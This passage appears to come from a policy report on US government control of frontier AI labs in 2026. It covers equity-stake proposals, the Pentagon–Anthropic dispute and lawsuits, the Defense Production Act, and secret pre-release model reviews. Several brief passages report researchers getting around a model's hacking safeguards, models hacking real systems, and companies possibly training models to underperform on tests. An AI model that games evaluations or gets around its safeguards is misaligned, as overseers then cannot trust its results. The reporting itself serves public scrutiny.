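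Executives at Microsoft and Meta, however, rejected the idea in June, and one AI lobbyist told Semafor that even the companies praising it would make no real effort to make it happen. Republican senators were also doubtful, and Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called the idea a "head-scratcher". Trump had promised a meeting with 12 to 15 chief executives, but it had not happened by mid-June, and new export controls on Anthropic's models were adding to tensions.

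Six months later, the government has announced no stake in OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Semafor had predicted that the government would probably never take stakes in AI companies. It also said that Trump would not give up soon and that companies find him hard to refuse, which his December comments about Nvidia fit.

### What 2 percent of an AI company would buy

Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* gives a simple sum to show why even a small stake might interest the government:

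0.02 × $3 trillion = $60 billion

The federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so $60 billion would cover roughly three days of spending, or give each American about $175. The $3 trillion is also a guess about the future. In June, Semafor expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be worth around $1 trillion each when they sold shares to the public, and 2 percent of $1 trillion is $20 billion.

The $60 billion would be in shares, not cash. The government could sell the shares, but that would end public ownership of them. It could wait for dividends, but AI companies tend to reinvest their money. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor he didn't expect normal dividends "for a very long time", and asked what an equity share would mean in that case. The fund might be a good investment over twenty years but still pay voters nothing before the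 next few elections.

A 2 percent stake would give the government very little control. It could vote its shares at the annual meeting but would usually lose if the other owners disagreed. It couldn't appoint the chief executive, decide what the next model is for, see the weights or stop a release. At some technology companies, even a much larger stake would not give it control, because the founders' shares carry extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta with less than a fifth of its shares.

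A golden share like the one in US Steel would give the government more control, because it could let officials block a sale to foreigners or the closure of a data centre. A large stake can also come with little control. Norway's government owns two thirds of the oil company Equinor but leaves commercial decisions to its managers. Sanders's fund could likewise hold an enormous stake in each company and collect money for the public while the companies kept choosing their own research. But if its shares carried full votes, a later government could use them to change the board.

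Getting such a stake would also be much harder than it was with Intel. Buying 9.9 percent of a $3 trillion company would cost $297 billion, more than thirty times what the government put into Intel. AI companies aren't waiting for federal grants that officials could convert into shares, and a tax like Sanders's needs an act of Congress. Without buying shares or passing a law, the government would have to persuade or pressure a company into giving it a stake. Semafor suggested that the export controls on Anthropic might be a step towards one. If so, the government would be using the controls to get a stake that gives it less power over the company than the controls do.

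Owning shares might even make a secret government project less likely. Axios points out that the government would have a financial reason to help these companies grow. If officials merged the leading labs and moved their best work into secure buildings, they would destroy much of the commercial value of the government's investment. A president who believed superintelligence was months away wouldn't care about that loss, but one who was only fairly worried might.

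### Sacks's objection, and the calls for nationalisation

David Sacks was Trump's chief adviser on AI until the spring of 2026 and still advises the White House. He has publicly cautioned against government stakes in the big AI companies, mostly because of his libertarian views and his worry about what Democrats could do with the shares once in power, according to Axios.

The second worry looks reasonable. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that by October progressives were already considering how to use the government's holdings for their own goals, with an eye on the 2028 election. An administration that wanted AI companies to protect jobs, for example, might start by voting the shares its predecessor had bought for profit. A Republican administration could use them for different ends. Either way, a modest stake could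 lead to more government control without anyone having planned it, which is a stronger reason to expect eventual state direction than Trump's remarks on Air Force One.

A few writers want full nationalisation rather than a modest stake. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called for it in August 2026, and another writer, Ackerman, did so in October. Schneier and Sanders had argued for years that governments should provide AI as a public service, because companies design theirs around profit. They want to make AI accountable to voters. Full nationalisation would put the state in charge, but no administration has proposed it.

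Aschenbrenner expected fear of a decisive weapon and of Chinese spies to push Washington to act, but the reasoning behind these proposals is almost never about either. Altman and Trump talk about sharing profits and making AI more popular, Bernie Sanders wants the public to have half of the wealth, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders want to curb the companies' power. Trump did mention on 5 June that America was ahead of China and should stay there, and his Genesis order describes a race for technological dominance. But he used the rivalry to argue for helping the companies, and a wealth fund isn't an obvious way to counter spying.

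The motive for public ownership affects how the government would use it. Officials who want profits need the companies to keep selling worldwide, while those who want a weapon may need them to stop. Those who want to curb the companies might slow AI development, which neither of the other groups would like. All three groups could vote for the same bill and later disagree about its purpose.

Shares could still lead to real control if an AI company ran out of money. In March 2009, when General Motors was surviving on federal loans, the Obama administration made its chief executive resign, although the government didn't yet own any of the company. That July the government took about 61 percent of a reorganised GM. It said it had no wish to run a car company, and largely left the new managers to decide which cars to make. It sold its last shares in December 2013.

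## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the power to compel a company

In early 2026, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic let it use the company's model Claude for any lawful purpose. Unlike General Motors in 2009, Anthropic had no federal loans and no government shareholder. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against the company, but when it refused the Pentagon's terms, he shut it out of military work instead.

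### Two limits in a contract

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what followed, and the facts it sets out are mostly undisputed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed the company to a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

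Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for the public. They allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without a person making the decision. These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

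In autumn 2025 the two sides began talks on putting Claude on GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" and drop all its restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. An agency can legally buy location records from data brokers, for instance, and an AI model could turn them into detailed histories of millions of people's movements. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered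 to help it move to another supplier.

The Pentagon held that commanders who answer to an elected president should decide how to use a lawful tool, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed in December that officers call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use. Michael said the episode had made officials wonder whether Anthropic might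 disable its software.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, defends the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but that it creates too much uncertainty if it supplies an essential system and keeps control over lawful uses of it.

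The two sides differed little in practice. On the day of the deadline, Lawfare's *The Pentagon Goes to War With Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's spokesman agreed the two disputed uses would be unlawful anyway. But the government heavily influences what counts as lawful. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force but does not ban the weapons, and a defence secretary can rewrite it. A contractual limit would survive such a change, which is why Anthropic wanted one and the Pentagon did not.

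### The ultimatum and the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to allow all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive military systems. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to buy, while the second implied that the military needed it.

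Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat by then.

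Officials produced the legal justification afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." So the Pentagon was still trying to buy from a company it had just called an unacceptable threat to national security. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had started using it.

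The Pentagon had little leverage as a customer. Its agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, and Amodei had already offered to walk away. The ban on contractors was a much greater threat to Anthropic, which told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about being associated with it.

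### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. They reached opposite results.

| | 2010 procurement law | 2018 supply chain law |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as intended |
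| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Position in November | Judge Lin has set the designation aside | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In the California case, the government's lawyers backed away from the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in military use. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon couldn't trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no legal power to order contractors to boycott it. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

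In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers even companies with good intentions, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it has no off switch. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military will need new versions. The majority also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deception and sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces restrictions in its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying Hegseth and being called a threat.

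On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

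Lawyers at Blank Rome are advising military contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. If many stop, the surviving designation will have much the same effect as the boycott that Lin ruled unlawful.

The Pentagon has taken longer than it planned to replace Anthropic's models. In March it gave itself 180 days, which ran out in early September. On 10 September Michael said about 90 percent of classified work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Swapping one finished product for others therefore took more than six months, even with rival companies eager to help. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude on a home computer would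 take four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil didn't yet let staff build AI agents or use it in their inboxes. Since the Pentagon has found it hard to install AI models, it would probably find it much harder to run the laboratories that make them.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Hegseth never issued a DPA order, so no court has ruled on one. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the most detailed analysis of what might have happened, and argues that whether the Act could compel Anthropic depends on exactly what the government demands. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

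A priority order is the easiest demand to defend, and the government routinely uses such orders, including for software. It would put the Pentagon ahead of other customers for the same Claude service they get. That would not have helped Hegseth, who already had access to Claude and objected to the terms.

The act also lets the president make a company accept a contract it is capable of fulfilling. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used this allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, has found that presidents have hardly used it since Korea, so there are few rulings on how far it goes.

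Hegseth seems to have wanted Claude without the two contractual limits. The government could argue that this is the same product on different terms, since the model would not change. Anthropic could answer that the limits are part of the service it sells, and that it offers no customer Claude without limits. Under the act's regulations, a company can normally turn down a buyer who won't accept its usual terms, but the Commerce Department can order otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side would be sure of winning, but the broad wording on allocation slightly favours the government.

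If a court decided that Claude without limits was a new product, the government's case would be weaker. Some federal agencies believe they can make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give them that power. Here too, the regulations let a company refuse such orders by default. Courts have also become suspicious of officials who find huge powers in vague laws, and the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that reason.

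An order to retrain Claude would be harder still to justify. Commercial versions of Claude refuse some requests because of how Anthropic trained them, and removing those refusals would mean making a different model. The government could reply that the DPA's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein compares such an order with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge refused one of those requests because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the DPA, so the Pentagon would have a stronger legal basis. But Anthropic could also argue that training decisions are speech, and that the government can't force it to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has not settled that question.

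Refusing such an order is a crime, so a company that received one would probably obey under protest and ask a court to suspend it, which can happen within days. Rozenshtein suggests that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change a company's behaviour. The threat did not work on Anthropic, though it may have worked on others. By late February other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

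Using the act this way would have weakened political support for it. The law is temporary and, when Hegseth made his threat, was due to expire at the end of September 2026 unless Congress extended it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, warned that using it against American companies would destroy support for it in both parties.

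### The steel mills of 1952

None of these DPA powers would let a president take over a company. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and less than eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The Court held that a president's order must rest on an act of Congress or on the Constitution, and that Truman's rested on neither. The government returned the mills, and the steelworkers went on strike for 53 days.

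In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize industries in labour disputes, and had decided against it. In an opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its wishes. By contrast, Congress had authorised wartime control of transport in 1916, a year before Woodrow Wilson took over the railways. In 1952 the DPA itself let the government take property, but Truman's officials thought its procedures too slow. Congress let that part of the act lapse in 1953.

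A president who seized OpenAI by decree would therefore be in much the same legal position as Truman. A DPA order to supply a model would be easier to defend, because Congress did authorise some compulsion. Either way, the companies could get a court hearing quickly. A president who wanted to keep control of a laboratory for years would need a new law.

The steel case gives a company much less protection when the government stops buying from it. Anthropic relied on the case to challenge Trump's order that federal agencies stop using its product, and this was one of the few claims it lost before Lin. She ruled that the company had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his constitutional authority by giving his own agencies that order.

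### What the Pentagon got by agreement

While the lawsuits went on, the Pentagon got most of what it wanted from other companies. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since the best model changes every month. He also said that military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

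Trump made this approach government policy on 5 June, when he signed a presidential memorandum on AI in national security. Three days earlier, he had issued an executive order on the voluntary review of powerful models (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The memorandum directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, and to adapt commercial and open-source technology. It also addresses Michael's complaint about Anthropic, since agencies must now ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on.

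Parts of the memorandum go beyond buying. Trump ordered the government to build high-security computing facilities and set up a "strategic reserve" of leading AI experts from outside government. Aschenbrenner's Project would need both. But the facilities are meant to run AI systems that will come from companies. The evidence for a state-led project would be much stronger if officials started to train general-purpose models in the facilities, or used the reserve to recruit researchers for a government laboratory.

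The memorandum also tells the defence secretary to update the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, the subject of one of Anthropic's two limits. A supplier that has agreed to all lawful uses will have to accept whatever the new policy permits.

### A first step towards state direction?

Throughout the dispute, the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of a model that Anthropic had already built. It did not ask to own the model, approve the research plan, choose the staff or decide what Anthropic would train next. Of the six measures of state control, its demand affected only who decides on release and use, and only for the military's copies.

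Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at Jones Walker, call the threat of compulsion probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history, because they see it as an attempt to make a company redesign its product's safety features. Judging by the evidence in Lin's order, Hegseth demanded less than that. He wanted Claude without the contract's limits and did not ask for a retrained model.

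But one demand could easily lead to the other. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic willingly fixed the problem. If a military model kept refusing lawful orders and its maker would not change it, the Pentagon would have a strong reason to demand control over training. Katsas's reasoning would support that demand, because he saw the risk as the company's power to shape each new version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that his colleague Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, a description that fits every company's models.

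Officials who worry about a supplier's control over training could supervise the training themselves, but so far they have chosen to buy from several suppliers instead. Hegseth dropped the DPA threat within three days and shut Anthropic out, which left him with less influence over its research than a customer has. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the administration was moving towards running the laboratories. Using eight companies also makes the military less dependent on any one of them, which weakens one of the pressures towards tighter control that The Cairo Review lists.

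The threat could still change what companies build, even without further orders. Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement applies to every company with a military contract, and some may train their models to accept military tasks rather than risk a blacklist. That would give the Pentagon some influence over development. Each company would still set its own research agenda and could give up military work if it found the terms intolerable, though the pressure on contractors would make leaving expensive.

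The government would be most tempted to use compulsion if only one company had a model that the military badly needed. Mythos came close to being such a model in April, when agencies wanted it for cybersecurity despite the blacklist. They got it through talks with Anthropic, which was happy to provide it. If a company with such a model refused, a president could try a DPA order within days, but would still need Congress to take over the company.

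## How Washington took a say over the release of powerful models

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not offer it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a small group of partners, including big technology companies and banks, access for defensive work. Less than four months later, the US government had a secret procedure for reviewing such models before release and had already forced two of Anthropic's newer models offline.

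Mythos Preview is the closest thing yet to the frightening demonstration in Aschenbrenner's forecast, and it alarmed officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about it, O'Brien reports in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). David Sacks later said that Dario Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting all new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). It was also looking for a way around the Pentagon's blacklist so that agencies could use Anthropic's latest models.

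| Date (2026) | Step | Days since the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | – |
| 21 May | Trump cancels the signing of an order on AI security | 44 |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised version, Executive Order 14409 | 12 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 7 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts both models under export controls | 3 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved partners use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | 14 |
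| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | 4 |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release | 8 |
| 17 July | CNBC reports that the government now decides who gets early access | 9 |
| 1 August | Deadline for the review framework, which the White House says it met | 15 |
| 4 August | Companies go through the framework at the White House, and a report of secret safety measures appears the next day | 3 |
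| 13 October | A Lawfare article calls the system de facto licensing | 70 |
| 19 October | Emil Michael's threat of further export controls becomes public | 6 |
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes AI findings on cryptography | 42 |
| 3 December | The US standards agency responds | 3 |

Some of these are the dates of news reports, so the government may have begun approving users before 17 July.

### The order Trump cancelled

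Trump had invited technology executives to the Oval Office on 21 May to watch him sign the first version of the order. He cancelled the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to a summary by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". Aschenbrenner expected competition with China to push Washington towards control of AI, but here Trump gave it as his reason for holding back.

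Trump signed the revised order twelve days later without a ceremony. An earlier draft had asked companies to give the government 90 days with a new model, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The final order sets the period at 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* connects the retreat with industry complaints about overregulation.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, thought the industry had gained very little. He wrote that Sacks had delayed the order but "lost the war", because Trump then signed practically the same document. Cooksey seems to be right, since the government still sets the standard for which models need review and still helps choose who gets them first.

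Some of this resembled the Biden order that Trump had revoked when he returned to office. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the new order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered" the need for something it had hastily dismantled.

### How a review works

Trump gave the agencies 60 days to work out the details. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a company that takes part goes through roughly these steps:

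1. The company asks whether a model it is developing needs review.
2. Officials put the model through a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of its hacking ability.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the company gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
5. The company and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get it next.

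Under the order, the 30 days run until the company gives the model to trusted partners, although press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the government could be finished with a model in a month and the public could still wait much longer for it.

The test covers only hacking. A model that could design a dangerous biological virus or automate AI research would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking, although general-purpose models that are very strong in one of these areas tend to be strong in the others. The order also sets no rules on what a company may train, how much compute it may use or what the model should be for.

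Trump's order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. This wording covers only the section it appears in, so it is narrower than the ban on such requirements that Defense One describes. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and officials used one of those powers ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a new body for finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The order also calls for more hiring through the US Tech Force, a recruitment programme that started in December 2025 and had brought in ten people by late May.

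### Eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. They were the same model, but Fable 5 was released to the public with strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials had told the company that this release would be the first test of the new order. Government testers had tried Fable 5 beforehand. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved its release.

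On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told the White House that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Cai and Haslett report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026) that officials say they then spent a frantic 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June.

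The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners on its own staff in the United States. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick's stated reason for the licence requirement was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

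The evidence of danger looks weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the exploit. Anthropic had billions of dollars at stake in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic adds that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

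Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also explained that Commerce could act so fast because the departments of State, Defense and Energy, which review applications for export licences, do not have to approve a letter that tells a company it needs one. Lutnick could therefore stop a product with hundreds of millions of users without first getting the rest of the government to agree. A national AI project would need that agreement and money from Congress.

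The legal basis for the controls was also doubtful. Lawyers at the firm Mayer Brown explain in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, or using one over the internet as an export. It had taken the opposite view of cloud software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give the department the power it seemed to assume it already had. A customer with employees in Canada sued. By withdrawing the controls within three weeks, the department made a court ruling on that power less likely.

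The controls ended in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and a large amount of compute for testing and research.

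Export controls had thus made Anthropic change its behaviour, which the threat to use the Defense Production Act had failed to do in February. But Anthropic was much more willing to give way this time. It already supported a power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress wrote it into law with clear rules, as it said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Better safeguards, unlike unrestricted military use, did not conflict with its principles.

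The controls also conflicted with the programme the government had been running since July 2025 to sell American AI abroad. They cut off every foreign customer from the best American models overnight. Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the strategy behind the export programme was evidently "no longer relevant" to the people making decisions. Michael Aaron Cody argues in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar abilities were available elsewhere.

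### Who may use the strongest models

OpenAI planned an open launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, for 26 June. At the government's request, it restricted the launch to a small group of customers approved by the administration (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Sam Altman called this "bad news", and the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. The government cleared the model for broad release twelve days later.

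Anthropic and OpenAI had invented this kind of restricted release themselves. Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, and OpenAI had a similar group, called Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had taken over choosing the partners (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a copy of CNBC's report). The companies would need government approval to add partners to a launch. The decisions would go through a new programme called Gold Eagle, which Quartz (2026) describes as a central body with authority over access.

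A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases by private companies. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the White House calls participation voluntary while CNBC's sources contradict it. Both accounts could be technically true. A company might be free to release a model to everyone, but need approval if it wanted the government to endorse early access for some customers. After what had happened to Anthropic in June, though, few executives would have tested whether they could release a model without approval.

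### A framework that outsiders can't read

The White House finished the review framework by its own deadline of 1 August but would not disclose the contents or who had seen them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 4 August it went through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, and said it had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and were also working with the administration on secret safety measures (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). Members of Congress attacked the government's strategy as "ad-hoc". Companies had recently disclosed cases in which their models hacked real systems.

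Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them. It's harder to see why the rest has to be secret. The public and most of the industry don't know the threshold for review or the names of the trusted partners, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The plan would reportedly exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, 2026).

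That exemption may be unavoidable, since nobody can choose the users of a model that anyone can download. But it weakens the restrictions, because Chinese open models are only some months behind the best American ones. If the government restricts a dangerous hacking ability in June, an attacker may be able to download a model with a similar ability by the end of the year.

In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) argues that the secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework over open-source developers, who were mostly left out. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that other businesses wanted to become trusted partners but didn't understand how the programme worked. In mid-October the framework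 was still unpublished, and Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was asking in his Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered and whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

### Voluntary, with a threat attached

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the government is acting as a licensing authority because it sets the standard, approves the early users and clears the public release. It has also punished a company that displeased it. He accepts that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate, but objects that Congress never granted this power and that a president could use it in secret to favour his friends. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with disclosure and a right to challenge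 them in court.

People on the right have said much the same. An essay on the website of the Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), calls the order a disguised system of compulsory approval and says that nobody, including the administration, knows how to get approved. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that the NSA director could use so much discretion against companies such as Anthropic.

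In *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Reddy explains why companies would join even without a threat. The benchmark is classified, so a company has to take part to learn whether its model is covered. The government also helps choose the early users, which gives a participating company something valuable to offer them. Reddy finds it unlikely, after June, that a company would decline and bet that the government would do nothing.

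Officials have encouraged that conclusion. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure. In October the Pentagon's Emil Michael went further. He agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and said the government had many other tools, including action by the Justice Department. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he claimed that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw a model whose safeguards people had got around. Anthropic's side denies that it refused.

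A procedure is not voluntary in the ordinary sense if companies join it because an official has threatened to shut down their products. Still, the threat has only been partly tested. The June controls applied to a company that had already let the government examine its model. A company that declined to take part at all might fight in court, where Commerce's legal position looks weak.

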